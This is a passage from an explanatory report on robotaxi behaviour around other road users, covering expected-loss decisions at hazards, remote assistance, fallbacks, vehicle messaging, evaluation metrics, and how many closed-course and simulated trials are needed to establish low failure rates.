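In the earlier example, one stopped car meant a 27% chance of a hazard. The average loss is then 3.4 for creeping, 5 for waiting and 270 for passing at speed, so the robotaxi should creep. Three drivers who had stopped independently raised the chance to 99%. The average loss for creeping is then 9.9, so the robotaxi should wait. Waiting becomes better than creeping when the chance of a hazard, *p*, exceeds about 44%, the point where 1 + 9*p* = 5.

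A robotaxi that mistakes a queue of three cars for independent evidence of a hazard will wait when it should creep, which wastes some time. It is more serious to mistake three cars driving past in a line for independent evidence that the road is safe. Passing at speed is best only when the chance of a hazard is below about 0.1%. In the earlier example, one car driving past without stopping lowered the chance to about 0.2%, so the robotaxi should still creep. If it treated three such cars in a line as independent, it would estimate the chance at about 0.002% (one in 42,000) and pass at speed.

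The answer also depends on how safe creeping is. The 10-point penalty for creeping when there is a hazard assumes that the robotaxi always stops in time. If it had a 1% chance of causing the 1,000-point harm in that situation, the penalty would rise to about 20. The robotaxi should then wait whenever the probability of a hazard is above about 21%, so it should wait at 27%. Kit Kat died under a car that was only just pulling away, so designers shouldn't assume that low speed removes the danger.

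### When waiting blocks an ambulance

Now suppose an ambulance is stuck behind the robotaxi, and blocking it adds a penalty of 200. The total penalty for waiting is then 205. Creeping forward clears the way if there is no hazard. If there is a hazard, the robotaxi has to stop partway and still blocks the ambulance. A crash would also block it.

The robotaxi may have another option, such as pulling into a driveway. Suppose this has a penalty of 15 and lets the ambulance past whether or not there is a hazard.

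| Action | 27%, no ambulance | 99%, no ambulance | 27%, ambulance | 99%, ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at speed | 270 | 990 | 324 | 1,188 |
| Wait | 5 | 5 | 205 | 205 |
| Creep | 3.4 | 9.9 | 57 | 208 |
| Pull into a driveway | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

At these chances of a hazard, the driveway is worth using only if the ambulance is there, and then it is by far the best choice in both cases. If there is nowhere to pull in, creeping forward is better than waiting as long as the chance of a hazard is below about 98% with the ambulance, or 44% without it. A robotaxi that is 60% sure of a hazard should therefore wait on an empty street but creep forward if an ambulance is behind it.

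Some planners could miss this because they count only the robotaxi's own delay or never generate a path into a driveway. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that had to make room for a truck on a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's cars did not traditionally use private driveways, so a remote assistant guided this one to make more room.

### What to ask a remote assistant

An assistant's answer is most useful when it could change what the car does. With no ambulance and a 27% chance of a hazard, a perfect answer with no penalty for asking would let the robotaxi pass at speed if the road was clear and wait if it wasn't. The average loss would fall from 3.4 to about 1.4. If the chance of a hazard was 99%, the robotaxi would wait anyway, so the same answer would barely reduce the loss. Robotaxis that ask questions with obvious answers also use up assistants' time, as they did during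 the San Francisco blackout.

The wording of the question to the assistant matters too. According to the NTSB, the robotaxi on East Oltorf Street asked whether the vehicle it had detected was a school bus with active signals. A "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the assistant had not noticed them. It would be safer to ask separately whether the stop arm was out, offer "can't tell" as an answer, and keep the robotaxi stopped until the assistant confirmed that the arm was folded away. Nobody has yet established why this assistant answered wrongly, so better wording might not have helped.

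Some companies' cars propose a plan instead. A Motional car stops, describes the situation and suggests what to do, and the assistant can approve the suggestion or draw another path. This is quick, but someone who approves good plans all day may start approving them without looking closely. May Mobility, which also has assistants review plans, records their shifts and turns poorly handled cases into training exercises.

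Assistants can check a plan only against what they can see. Waymo's assistants have live views from the outside cameras, a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and the ability to rewind. Rewinding could show an assistant that a cat had walked under the car. The three-dimensional picture is less reliable for this, because it leaves out anything the software missed.

In its Senate inquiry, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports typical one-way transmission delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, including 150 for Waymo's American assistants and 250 for those in the Philippines. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote *driving* dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has found the equivalent limit for remote assistance.

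For a stationary car, the time an assistant takes to think probably matters more than a 250-millisecond delay. A pedestrian walks about 35 centimetres in 250 milliseconds but 7 metres in five seconds. The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan, so being outside the United States doesn't explain that mistake. Assistants abroad could still be less familiar with American school buses, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence, not an American one.

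### Who has the final say

All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because the robotaxi in Austin acted on a wrong answer about the school bus.

Both could be partly right. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, and refuse to drive into a cyclist. But if it asked because it did not understand the scene, it can't check the answer in the same way. In Austin, the lane past the bus was physically clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong.

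Given the costs above, an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes is still helpful as long as the car keeps looking for itself. Suppose the chance of a hazard is 27%, and the assistant always recognises a clear road but misses one hazard in 20. If the robotaxi passes at speed whenever the assistant reports a clear road, its average cost is 14.8, which is worse than creeping without asking. If it creeps after a "clear" and waits otherwise, its average cost is about 2.1.

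A car that makes the final decision may also reject good advice, a problem that Smith thinks deserves more attention. Tesla staff can avoid this by driving the car remotely as a last resort, but they can take control only once it has almost stopped. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. By February 2026, the company had used it only in training. Tools like these could clear an ambulance's path sooner, but the car then depends on a good connection and on a person who can see everything nearby.

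### What to do while no answer comes

Before the software sends a question, it should decide how long and where the car will wait. At 25 miles per hour, a car that sends its question 100 metres before an obstruction has about nine seconds to get an answer. That may be enough, and if no answer comes, the car can still turn off or stop somewhere harmless. If it sends the question only after reaching the junction, it will already be blocking the junction.

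Companies describe different fallbacks in their letters to the senator. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection, and can drive on to find a suitable place to stop. A Motional car that can't resolve a problem remotely stays stopped until field staff arrive. If an assistant fails to respond for any reason, Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

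Aurora's wording covers slow replies, which a fallback for lost connections could miss. During the blackout, many cars could reach Waymo but had to wait for someone to reply. If no answer arrives within a set time, a car should act as if it had lost its connection. Companies can also keep queues from forming. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are, and can bring in more of them or make fewer robotaxis available.

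Remote advice can't help a Waymo that wrongly registers a scene as ordinary, because the car doesn't ask for help and nobody is watching it. This may have happened when one turned through the arrest in Los Angeles. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) notes that when the ambulance was blocked in Austin, the people who urgently needed help were outside the car. Certain events nearby, such as an officer approaching the window, should therefore make a car contact an assistant even if the software's confidence is high.

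On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced at the same time that he was working on a bill to set standards for assistants' location, qualifications and transmission delays, and to require companies to report. These standards would not necessarily cover how a car words its questions or what it does when nobody answers. Regulators could test both by sending a car difficult questions and late or wrong replies on a closed track.

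### Messages from authorities and other vehicles

An AV could also receive a warning before its sensors detect anything. Authorities can send messages to a company, as California's emergency geofencing rules now allow, and vehicles could exchange messages by radio about their position, braking or hazards ahead.

| Anomaly | The AV's own sensors | Message from an authority | Message from another vehicle |
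|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen mattress | Detect it on arrival | Probably too late | Could warn cars further back |
| Blackout | Detect one dark signal at a time | Could cover the whole area | Could report dark signals ahead |
| Planned lane closure | Detect cones and signs | Could arrive before the AV does | Could report where the cones are |
| Approaching ambulance | Detect its siren and lights | Could clear the route in advance | The ambulance could send its route |
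| Loading school bus | Detect its lights and stop arm | Little use | The bus could report that its arm is out |
| Cat under the car | Detect nothing | No use | No use |

Messages from authorities work best for events that are planned or last a long time. A road crew knows about a lane closure before any car arrives, so a digital notice could have helped with the closed freeway lanes that led to one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls, which Rivers describes. A mattress that two drivers clear in two minutes will usually be gone before an official hears of it. In a shooting, dispatchers may know the location early but have more urgent work than drawing a zone on a map. Kevin Mullin's federal bill would at least give dispatchers standard procedures for dealing with AV companies during fires, crashes and road closures (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis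 During Emergencies*).

Messages between vehicles could arrive much faster, but only from vehicles with the equipment. If 20% of cars had it, three cars stopped at a hazard would have about an even chance of including at least one that could send a warning. A single company's robotaxis can share warnings without waiting for other cars to be equipped. If the first one to get stuck in a street warned the others, they could take another route instead of queuing behind it.

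Shared warnings can also start an information cascade. Suppose one car detects a hazard and warns the next, which stops and sends a warning of its own, and so on. The tenth car could receive nine warnings based on a single detection. Each message should therefore record whether the sender detected the hazard itself, and when. The sender also has to prove its identity, because otherwise someone with a radio could close a street by sending false warnings.

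A message may be out of date by the time a car acts on it. If a geofence requires a robotaxi to leave a street but a firefighter in front of it is holding up a palm, the robotaxi should stay where it is, because the firefighter can see what is happening now.

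## How can social compliance be tested?

The usual scores for driving software can miss both errors: failing to join a sensible response and joining a mistaken one. According to Delavari and colleagues, the most common scores in research that uses the CARLA simulator are how often the car completes its trip, how often it crashes, how far it strays from its lane, and a combined driving score. A robotaxi that sits behind the mattress for half an hour would still score perfectly on crashes and lane keeping.

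### What the usual scores leave out

Crashes are too rare to be a good measure of how well a car behaves around people. A company would need hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show that its fatality rate matched that of human drivers (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*). Crash counts also leave out incidents without a collision, such as when the Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin.

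Counting broken rules helps test some aspects of social compliance. According to *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a planner can score almost perfectly on standard tests while regularly violating traffic rules. The benchmark therefore checks 29 types of scenario with traffic signs. Its main score requires the car both to obey the sign and to reach its destination, because a car that gets stuck halfway through a turn hasn't shown that it would have obeyed.

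But a rule count also penalises sensible departures from the rules. One widely used score, EPDMS, gives a car zero for lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. Anyone who drove round the mattress would get that zero. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 663 pairs of paths in which one kept to its lane and the other made more progress. A human driver had taken one path in each pair, and the annotator preferred that path in 608 pairs, or 91.7%. The annotator, one of the researchers, left out ambiguous pairs, so the figure reflects one expert's view of fairly clear cases.

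*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used more annotators' judgements. The researchers searched recordings for moments when human drivers scored badly on the same rules, and asked people whether the driving was reasonable. The annotators judged only 15.3% of the 33,577 two-second samples unreasonable. Given one reasonable and one unreasonable sample, EPDMS would score the reasonable one higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. EPDMS probably does better on ordinary driving, because the researchers had picked samples that the rules handle badly. Their alternative uses a vision-language model to select which rules matter in each scene, and it reached 79%. That could help engineers sort through recordings, but it is too inaccurate to decide whether a car is fit for the road.

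Another common measure is the average distance between a planner's path and the one a human driver took. The human's path counts as correct, so a planner that followed the other cars past the school bus on East Oltorf Street would get an excellent score. A planner that goes round an obstacle by a different but equally good route would get a worse score. Some rule-based scores have the same bias. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) identifies rules that in effect measure closeness to the recorded driver, which lowers the scores of planners that drive well but don't imitate people.

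None of these measures records who made the effort to avoid whom. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (2025) finds the same gap in research on robots among pedestrians, which usually measures distance, speed and smoothness. A robot can score well on all three because the pedestrians get out of its way.

### Asking people to rate the driving

For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) made 576 simulated videos of a car driving through 92 scenes in different ways. Sixty-five people who had each driven more than 20,000 miles in North America watched pairs of videos and picked the more reasonable drive. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

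In 763 pairs, more than 90% of the raters agreed, but in 180 pairs the split was 60–40 or closer. The median rater agreed with the group's overall ranking 84% of the time. No AV can satisfy everyone. *ScenicRules* (2026), which tests a ranked set of rules on the same data, accepts that a perfect match is unlikely.

The ratings exposed a weakness in ranked rules. An expert-written rulebook ranked driving on the correct side of the road above keeping clear of vehicles to the right, but in one scene all 14 raters preferred a car that went slightly onto the wrong side to one that passed much too close to another vehicle. A driver going around the mattress makes a similar choice.

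Ratings can also be wrong. In another scene, five of 34 raters preferred the video of the car hitting a pedestrian to the one of it hitting a vehicle, and two models trained on the ratings made the same choice. Some of those raters may not have realised what happened, because the videos didn't always show collisions clearly. The scenes had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users never reacted to the car, so raters couldn't see whether it had confused anyone.

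Waymo's researchers collected ratings for real scenes. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 short segments of unusual driving. They looked for scenes with hazards or disruptions such as debris, emergency vehicles and uniformed people directing traffic. Such scenes made up about 0.03% of the distance in a sample of 6.4 million miles.

For each rated scene, raters found the moment when the car had to make a decision and chose three possible paths for the next five seconds. Each path started with 10 points. Raters deducted 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. They could deduct more if a path had several faults.

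The rater feedback score compares a planner's path with these three. A path that stays within a permitted distance of a rated one gets the same points. Farther away, the points shrink quickly:

score = rater's points × 0.1<sup>*d* − 1</sup>

Here *d* is the planner's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. The result is the average of the best matches at three and five seconds, raised to 4 if it is lower.

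This is a better target than imitation. One planner that competed on the dataset came among the closest to the recorded drivers' paths but had a lower rater score than most of its rivals. At an anomaly, though, the details of the score could cause trouble:

- Crossing a solid line to pass the mattress could lose 2 points for legality, while waiting behind it might lose only 1 for inefficiency. The point system could then decide the case, whatever the raters thought of the scene.
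- For a path that starts at a near standstill, the permitted distance at five seconds is 3.6 metres forwards or backwards. A car that should stay put for a police officer could roll forward 3.5 metres and still get full marks, provided it had moved no more than 2 metres by the third second.
- A harmless but unusual detour and a serious crash can both score 4.

The recorded road users also can't respond to the planner's choice, and five seconds is too short to show whether a car helped clear a road.

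Some newer datasets include explanations as well as paths. *nuReasoning* (2026) adds human-checked explanations to 20,000 clips of unusual scenes. An explanation is only useful if the car acts on it, and a model that correctly describes an officer's stop signal may still plan to drive on. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) tests whether models' explanations match their planned actions.

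### Simulated traffic that reacts

A simulator can let other drivers respond to the AV, but the AV's score then depends on how realistic those drivers are. A planner can look socially skilled because the simulated drivers are easy to predict. Many tests use simple cars that follow a formula for keeping their distance from the vehicle in front. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with cars whose behavior was learned from recordings, and found that rule-based planners lost some of the advantage they had in the simpler traffic.

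Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, thought that a simulator could be good enough for some tests but not others. It might show whether an AV stays stopped after recognising a police officer, but not whether the AV's cameras would recognise one in the rain.

Simulated tests can miss real failures if the simulator is easier than reality, and can report false ones if it has unrealistic faults. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of this problem. Only 61 reported more than one broad kind of measurement, for example by comparing both the sensor data and the car's behaviour with reality. Even those measurements don't show which differences from reality would change a test's result.

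Testers can also combine real and simulated elements. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares pure simulation, a real vehicle in a virtual setting, mixed reality and fully real tests. Some failures appeared in one kind of test but not in another. Mixed reality gave the car more realistic sensor data without reducing safety, so it could suit trials in which a child or cyclist appears suddenly.

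### Trials and surveys with real people

A real officer or firefighter can give the signals on a closed course. Cruise and Waymo demonstrated vehicles at a summit that Trefz and colleagues held in April 2024. A demonstration shows what a car can do when its company has prepared for it, so in a proper trial the responders would choose the signals without telling the company beforehand. The trial could use scenarios from Trefz and colleagues' catalogue, which includes crashes and traffic management. They list validation as one of the remaining steps.

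Surveys can establish what people expect before anyone builds a test. Golchoubian and colleagues found that when the automated golf cart met a single pedestrian, people in the passenger role felt much safer if it passed on the right than if it waited for the pedestrian to clear the way, while those in the pedestrian role showed no clear preference. A company that surveyed only its customers could therefore misjudge what people outside the vehicle prefer.

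Researchers can also ask people about an encounter they have just had. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) recommends measuring legibility, or how easily someone can work out what a car will do next. It suggests asking after the drive so the questions don't interfere with driving. No standard questionnaire exists for encounters between drivers and AVs, but researchers can adapt existing ones for robots, which ask, for example, whether the robot's behaviour was socially appropriate.

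### What regulators ask for

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a companion regulation that requires virtual, track and road tests. GlobalAutoRegs also records that Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

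This approach lets a manufacturer design a test for dark traffic signals but doesn't set a passing score. The first version also leaves out remote assistance, external displays and connectivity, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists as topics for later work. Remote assistance was the main bottleneck in San Francisco's blackout, and lost connectivity apparently stopped the cars in Wuhan.

The British government published its draft safety principles on 17 June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026), and the consultation on them ends in September (Beyond the Vote, 2026). The first of the ten principles is obedience to traffic law and the Highway Code (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Their themes also include interaction with other road users and adapting to road conditions (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles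 for automated vehicles*). The government will use the principles to authorise vehicles and to evaluate each fleet every year. It has also held structured discussions with members of the public about what "careful and competent" driving means (Department for Transport, *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*). The annual evaluation would be a good place to measure needless waiting as well as dangerous driving.

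### A complete test at a dark signal

The following test could run on a closed course with a four-way junction whose lights are off. A robotaxi arrives along with six cars driven by people. The testers vary three things:

- **Who signals to the robotaxi:** nobody, a police officer or a civilian in ordinary clothes. The officer and the civilian each signal either "stop" or "go", which makes five possibilities.
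- **What the other cars do:** they go or hold back.
- **Whether the way is clear:** it is, or a dummy cyclist is approaching from behind a parked van.

This gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 conditions. The testers write down the right response to each one before the trials begin. Eight of them might look like this:

| Signal | Other cars | The way ahead | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Go in turn | Clear | Stop, then go in turn |
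| None | Hold back | Cyclist | Hold back too |
| Officer: stop | Go anyway | Clear | Stay stopped until the officer signals otherwise |
| Officer: go | Hold back | Clear | Go promptly |
| Officer: go | Go | Cyclist | Let the cyclist pass, then go |
| Civilian: stop | Go | Cyclist | Stop and look again |
| Civilian: go | Hold back | Clear | Check the junction, then go |
| Civilian: go | Go | Cyclist | Hold back |

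In half of the "officer: stop" trials, the officer should then lower their arm and turn away, because Waymo has had to recall cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. If a civilian signals "stop" for no good reason, the robotaxi should pause, check and then continue within a set time, perhaps 30 seconds. Testers should also vary the people, clothing, weather and light.

The testers record four results. A *failure to join* means that the people around the robotaxi were right and it didn't follow them, whether it sat still after someone correctly waved it on or drove on while others held back for the cyclist. A *wrongful joining* means that it followed people who were wrong. If it follows the other cars past an officer's raised palm, it makes both errors, and the testers should count both.

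A single accuracy score would not show whether a robotaxi copies other people only when they are right. If they are right in 90% of the trials, a robotaxi that always copies them scores 90% but fails every trial in which they are wrong.

The third result is the time from the robotaxi's arrival until all seven vehicles have crossed. Testers should compare it with the time in runs where a person drives a similar car in the robotaxi's place. Timing the whole group matters because a robotaxi could cross ten seconds sooner by pushing in but delay everyone else by a minute.

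Finally, the testers find out whether other road users understood what the car was doing. Passengers in the other vehicles press a button as soon as they think they know whether the robotaxi will go or wait, and the testers compare their predictions with what it did. Drivers would find a button distracting, so they answer questions afterwards. The statement "I would not have expected this behaviour", from Golchoubian and colleagues' survey, would work well here.

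### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the robotaxi gets through every trial of one condition without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of *n* independent successes in a row would be 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

0.99<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

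To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials without a failure. They need 473 trials in total if one fails, and 628 if two fail. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

A good car can easily fail a test that requires 299 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of passing. Testers should therefore plan a longer series that allows a few failures, and fix its length in advance.

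Running 299 trials in each of the 20 conditions takes 5,980 trials, or about 150 days at 40 a day. Running only 300 in total, 15 per condition, and combining the results could miss a problem that occurs in just one condition. A robotaxi that failed 10% of the time in one condition and never in the other 19 would have a 21% chance of completing all 300 trials without a failure.

The conditions need different standards. Few people would mind a needless ten-second wait at one crossing in 100, but hitting the cyclist in one trial in 100 would be intolerable. Testers could spend most of their trials on the conditions where a mistake could injure someone.

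Repeating the test can also make the result misleading. A robotaxi with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test. If its company can run the test ten times and report only the best result, the chance of reporting a pass is about 40%.

### Why simulated trials may count for less

A simulator can run 5,980 trials overnight, but they may not be independent. If the software and the simulated scene are identical each time and neither includes any randomness, 299 runs all give the same result and count as one trial. Small changes to the scene, such as moving the officer 10 centimetres, add little new information.

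Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations on each basic scene and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. If a company runs 30 variations on each of ten scenes and *ρ* is 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. If none of them failed, the company could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 15%.

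Independent trials may still be unrepresentative. Suppose a robotaxi fails at 0.5% of dark signals in ordinary conditions and 20% on rainy nights, which make up 5% of its encounters. Its true failure rate is about 1.5%, but a million trials in a simulator that omits rain or renders it poorly could give a rate of 0.5%. Closed courses have similar limits, because 299 trials with the same officer at the same junction are weak evidence of how the vehicle would respond to other officers elsewhere.

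Simulation is still the best way to search many situations for failures. Testers can then repeat a random selection of the failures and successes on a closed course. If the results there often differ from the simulated ones, the simulated failure count is weak evidence.

After a company has changed its car's software to pass a particular set of trials, passing them again is weak evidence that the car can handle new ones. Waymo's school-bus violations continued after a recall meant to end them. An outside tester should keep some scenes secret, use them once after each major update, and then replace them.

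### Testing the whole fleet

Waymo's cars already had the right rule for dark traffic signals before San Francisco's blackout, and a test of one car with an attentive remote assistant would probably have gone well. A fleet test therefore has to generate more requests for help than the staff can handle.

For example, a company could connect 800 simulated cars to its real assistants, at normal staffing, and raise the number of requests in steps until answers slow down. Meanwhile, city dispatchers would call the emergency line. The testers would record the longest wait, how many cars were blocking a junction while they waited, and how soon the managers suspended service. In a second run, nobody would answer the cars. A reasonable standard might be that no car blocks a junction for more than 30 seconds because of an unanswered request.

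To test how its cars respond to lost communications, the company could disconnect ten real cars on a closed course, some near a junction and others in a narrow street or on a ramp. The testers would note where each one stopped and whether a firefighter could move it. They should also watch what happens when the connection returns, because all the cars might send help requests at once.

SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and to have companies test those plans with the city. Some tests would be tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented emergency. Others would take place on the road if the city asked. A tabletop exercise might show that nobody is sure who can suspend service, but it wouldn't show that the telephone system fails under a load of 30 calls.

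An exercise with 100 cars counts as one trial of a fleetwide failure, because the cars share software, staff and a network. Four successful exercises would show only that the chance of failure in such an exercise is below about 53%. Exercises are useful for finding weaknesses, but no company could run enough of them to prove that fleetwide failures are rare.

### What operators would have to publish

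SFMTA asks for the number, length and location of stoppages, and argues that companies should not be able to keep events on public roads confidential. Outsiders who wanted to check a company's claims about social compliance would need more:

- every test condition, with the number of trials, both kinds of error, any abandoned attempts and the software version;
- how often the cars met dark signals, people directing traffic, blocked lanes and emergency scenes;
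- the time, place and length of every stop that held other people up, including those under two minutes;
- the number of requests for remote assistance, the number of assistants on duty, and the slowest response times as well as the average.

Companies could reasonably object to publishing test scenes that they or their rivals might train on. A regulator could release the scenes after using them.

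Outsiders also need to see some of the driving. If a regulator picked 299 encounters at random from a fleet's records, a reviewer could watch a one-minute clip of each in about five hours. If the reviewer found no failures, that would show that the failure rate on real streets was below 1%, and the result wouldn't depend on a simulator's accuracy. If reviewers miss half of all failures, the same result would show only that the rate was below 2%, so several people should rate each clip.

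The regulator shouldn't rely on the cars' software to identify encounters, because a car that mistakes an armed arrest for ordinary traffic won't record an encounter with the police. Reviewers would have to look for such cases in dispatch records and in randomly chosen minutes of ordinary driving.
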